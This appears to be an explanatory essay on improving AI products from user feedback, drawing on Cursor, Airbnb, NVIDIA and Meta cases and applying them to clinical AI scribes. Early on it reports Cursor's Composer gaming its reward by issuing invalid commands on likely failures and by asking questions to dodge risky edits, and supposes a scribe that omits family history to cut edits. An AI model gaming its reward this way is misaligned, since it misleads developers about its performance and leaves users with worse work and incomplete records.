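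Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, which makes larger changes at a programmer's request. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reported that Cursor had released new versions as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The post doesn't give margins of error or the length of the test.

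Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward. Cursor noticed the second problem because it was monitoring how often the model edited code.

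An AI scribe trained to reduce editing could learn a similar habit. Suppose clinicians edit the family history in 60% of drafts that include it, but add the missing history to only 50% of drafts that omit it. Omitting it would then reduce edits, which would look like an improvement to the vendor even as more incomplete notes entered the record.

The choice of measure matters even when nobody uses it directly as a reward. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says the company first tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and keep, and reports a 20% increase in that count with a new model. A scribe vendor could likewise count the clinical facts that remain after editing, but it would have to compare them with the recording to know whether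 they were right.

### Staff who check drafts before using them

Airbnb's customer support agents work more like clinicians, because they read an AI's suggested reply before deciding whether to send it. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a pilot with 40 agents and more than 5,000 cases. The agents compared two suggested replies, said whether they had used one and why, rated the documents the model had drawn on, and identified any information it had lacked.

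Training on this feedback raised the score for correct replies from 0.851 to 0.882. Training on feedback that Airbnb had collected separately from live work raised it to 0.868, so about half of the improvement didn't depend on feedback from live cases. Agents also used the suggestions 4.5% more often. With the new system, Airbnb could update its models in weeks instead of three months.

Preference alone was a poor guide to accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues at Airbnb trained a model on the replies that agents clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for citing the right sources fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on preferred replies that agents had also used raised the citation score to 0.137 but lowered helpfulness to 0.718. Jeong and colleagues similarly found that training on unfiltered edits made hospital summaries more like a clinician's but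 less accurate.

Only a small share of user feedback may lead to a specific fix. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA assistant that answers employees' questions about company matters. In three months it received 495 thumbs-down ratings, equivalent to about 2% of queries at its usual volume. The researchers traced 26 of these, about 5%, to software that sent questions to the wrong source. From a manual review of 250 complaints, they attributed another 3.2% to faulty rephrasing of questions. The two faults they fixed therefore accounted for fewer than one in ten complaints.

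One of the rephrasing errors involved a local abbreviation, which clinics also have trouble with. An employee asked about the "RESS planning team", and the software expanded this to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". Shukla and colleagues generated 5,000 artificial examples from queries like this, and training on most of them improved rephrasing accuracy by 3.7%. They measured the improvement on artificial queries too, so it doesn't show how often the software still rephrased employees' own questions incorrectly.

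### Fifteen versions of one chatbot

The longest record of repeated updates comes from Meta's social chatbots, which let people talk to invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions, eight of them released to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. The researchers trained each release on a selection of real conversations. Most of the reward came from trained annotators who compared responses, because the researchers found users' reactions too misleading to use directly in reinforcement learning. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up to polite farewells.

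Seven of the eight public releases increased use of the product in week-long A/B tests. Version 12 reduced use among active users by 2.9%, and the researchers concluded that they had overtrained it on a reward model that no longer matched what users wanted. The tests did not measure accuracy, which may not improve when a chatbot becomes more engaging.

The record is more useful for following particular faults. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 17.9% in version 4, rose to 22.2% in version 5, then fell to 5.8% by version 8. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 and declined after the team changed its training data and its guidelines for annotators. A clinician using version 4 of a scribe with this history might have thought a fault was nearly fixed, then seen it return with the next update.

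The process worked because people measured each fault and changed the training when one got worse, although Nie and colleagues call it self-correcting. A fault that nobody measured could have persisted or returned unnoticed.

They also report that the chatbot often replied in English to people writing in Hindi. The team collected examples from live conversations, trained on them and corrected the reward model's preference for English. The error rate on a set of difficult test cases fell from 75% to 1.5%. This is strong evidence that feedback from use can nearly eliminate a common, easily recognised error when developers deliberately try to fix it. The researchers don't report the rate in later versions.

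### Why a change to the weights may not last

Training a model on new examples changes the same weights that hold everything it learned before. If the new examples don't require an old skill, the training calculation doesn't penalise losing it. Researchers described this problem in small neural networks in the late 1980s and called it catastrophic forgetting.

Version 7 of Meta's chatbot began as Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model. The table compares the two models' recent scores on standard tests.

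| Test | Llama 70B | Chatbot, version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| Short programming problems (MBPP) | 86.0% | 66.6% |

The chatbot declined this much even though Nie and colleagues had mixed some of Llama's original training data into their own. Some of the decline may reflect a chattier style of answering, but users with mathematics problems would still get more wrong answers.

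Keeping old feedback in the training data helps. At Airbnb, a search model trained on old and new feedback together chose relevant documents with 8% higher precision on older cases than one trained only on new feedback, and 4% higher on recent cases. Meta's reward models also retained what they had learned as the team added data without discarding any. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in that month's data, and its December successor predicted 74.2% of the same choices. A scribe vendor whose contracts require it to delete old notes would find it harder to keep old feedback in its training data.

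**Direct edits to stored facts.** A developer can also change a fact by calculating a small adjustment to selected weights, without a full round of training. After $n$ separate edits, the weights are:

$$W_n = W_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \cdots + \Delta_n$$

Each adjustment $\Delta_i$ is supposed to change only one fact, but small side effects can accumulate. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tested two editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on 10,000 sequential edits. Both failed after only 2,000, with sharp declines in edit success and general language ability. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced such failures to the disruption of a few dominant patterns in the weights that support the model's general abilities.

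Newer methods do better. *HiEdit* (2026) reports general abilities close to the original model's on most tests after 10,000 successive edits, and strong performance up to 20,000. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that when each update is normalised, early edits can make later ones more reliable. The damage depends on the method, as it did in tests on medical facts. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Llama models edited with MEMIT produced nonsense such as random punctuation, while AlphaEdit preserved most general abilities after 100 edits.

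Fact editing might suit a change such as the new name for non-alcoholic fatty liver disease. It would do little to stop "Ozempic" being transcribed as "Olympic", because that mistake comes from the speech recogniser, and the language model already encodes the fact that Ozempic is a drug.

**Replacement models.** A new model can be better on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. Researchers call each such case a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as:

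$$\text{NFR} = \Pr(\text{new model wrong} \mid \text{old model right})$$

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such losses when language models judged how well documents matched a search. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to version 3.5 improved overall accuracy, but the new model got wrong 5.7% of the judgments the old model had got right. The loss was 6.7% from Llama 3 to 3.1 and 22.6% from Qwen 2.5 to 3.0. With a different prompt, the losses were much higher for nearly all the model families.

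The negative flip rate matters more than the average to someone who has corrected a scribe, because a successful correction is a case that the old system gets right. If each replacement undid a random 5.7% of the working corrections and restored none, four replacements would undo about 21% of them ($1 - 0.943^4 \approx 0.21$). The rate for clinical notes could be very different. *No Universal Signal* found no general way to predict which answers would get worse, so a vendor would have to retest every correction after an update, not just those that look vulnerable.

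### One clinic's correction among a million notes

Training on pooled feedback gives each error influence roughly in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose a scribe vendor trains on a million edited notes. Clinicians across the country corrected "Olympic" to "Ozempic" in 20,000 of them, while one clinic corrected an item from its own drug list in 20. Training tries to reduce the average loss over all $N$ notes:

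$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

If learning either correction lowers the loss by 2 on each note that contains it, learning "Ozempic" lowers the average loss by 0.04 and learning the clinic's correction lowers it by 0.00004. With batches of 128 notes, the size Han and colleagues used, about one batch in 390 would contain the clinic's correction.

A model may learn a rare correction from a few examples if the drug has a distinctive name and no other notes contradict the correction. But local corrections often conflict with what other people write. Suppose the clinic stocks only one brand of insulin glargine, so its clinicians add the brand name in those 20 notes. In 1,980 notes from elsewhere with similar transcripts, clinicians leave "insulin glargine" as it is. The clinic supplies 1% of the relevant examples, so a model that fits the data perfectly will write the brand name about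 1% of the time.

The vendor could give the clinic's notes more weight by generating extra examples, as NVIDIA did. If it expanded the 20 notes to 5,000, those would make up 72% of the relevant examples, and the model would start writing that brand name for patients at other clinics. Telling the model which clinic a note comes from could resolve the conflict, but with only 20 original notes the model might not learn to link the clinic with the brand name. A dictionary entry or stored correction avoids the problem because it applies only where the clinic wants it.

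Correcting the same error repeatedly may not add much weight either. Before training, Nie and colleagues removed near-duplicate conversations and limited any one character to 3% of the data. These are sensible ways to stop a few popular characters from dominating. But a scribe vendor that removed near-duplicates might discard most of one clinician's 50 nearly identical corrections.

Pooling feedback works much better for "Ozempic", for which there are 20,000 corrected notes. Coding assistants have also improved mostly through pooled feedback. Jackson and colleagues said that, as of March 2026, Cursor was still exploring how to tailor Composer to particular organisations.

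### From ratings to edited notes

A clinician's edit shows which words were wrong and what should replace them, while a thumbs-down on a 400-word draft doesn't show whether the problem was a drug name, a missing symptom or the length. Edits should therefore be easier for a vendor to learn from than the hearts and thumbs that Meta and OpenAI used.

Scribes produce much less data. Cursor's Tab handles over a thousand times as many requests in a day as the 376,596 notes that Sanmark and colleagues collected over about 18 months. Jackson and colleagues say that they need large batches to see progress, even with real users' responses to the current model. A scribe vendor with many hospital customers could pool enough notes to address common errors, but it probably could not retrain usefully every five hours.

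The harder difference to overcome is that a coding assistant has more to check its work against. It can usually read the files it is changing, and running the program may reveal a mistake. A scribe has no way to check a clinician's edit that nothing in its input supports, so rewarding it for matching such an edit would encourage it to guess.

Airbnb's pilot suggests one way to handle this. Its agents could mark information that the model had lacked, which separated a bad answer from a missing document. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of these marks when agents made them while handling the case, and 63.9% when they made them afterwards. Waiting made little difference for the other kinds of feedback. A scribe could similarly let a clinician mark an added HbA1c result as "from the chart" while she edits the note, so that the vendor would know the edit was ungrounded without relying on a classifier.
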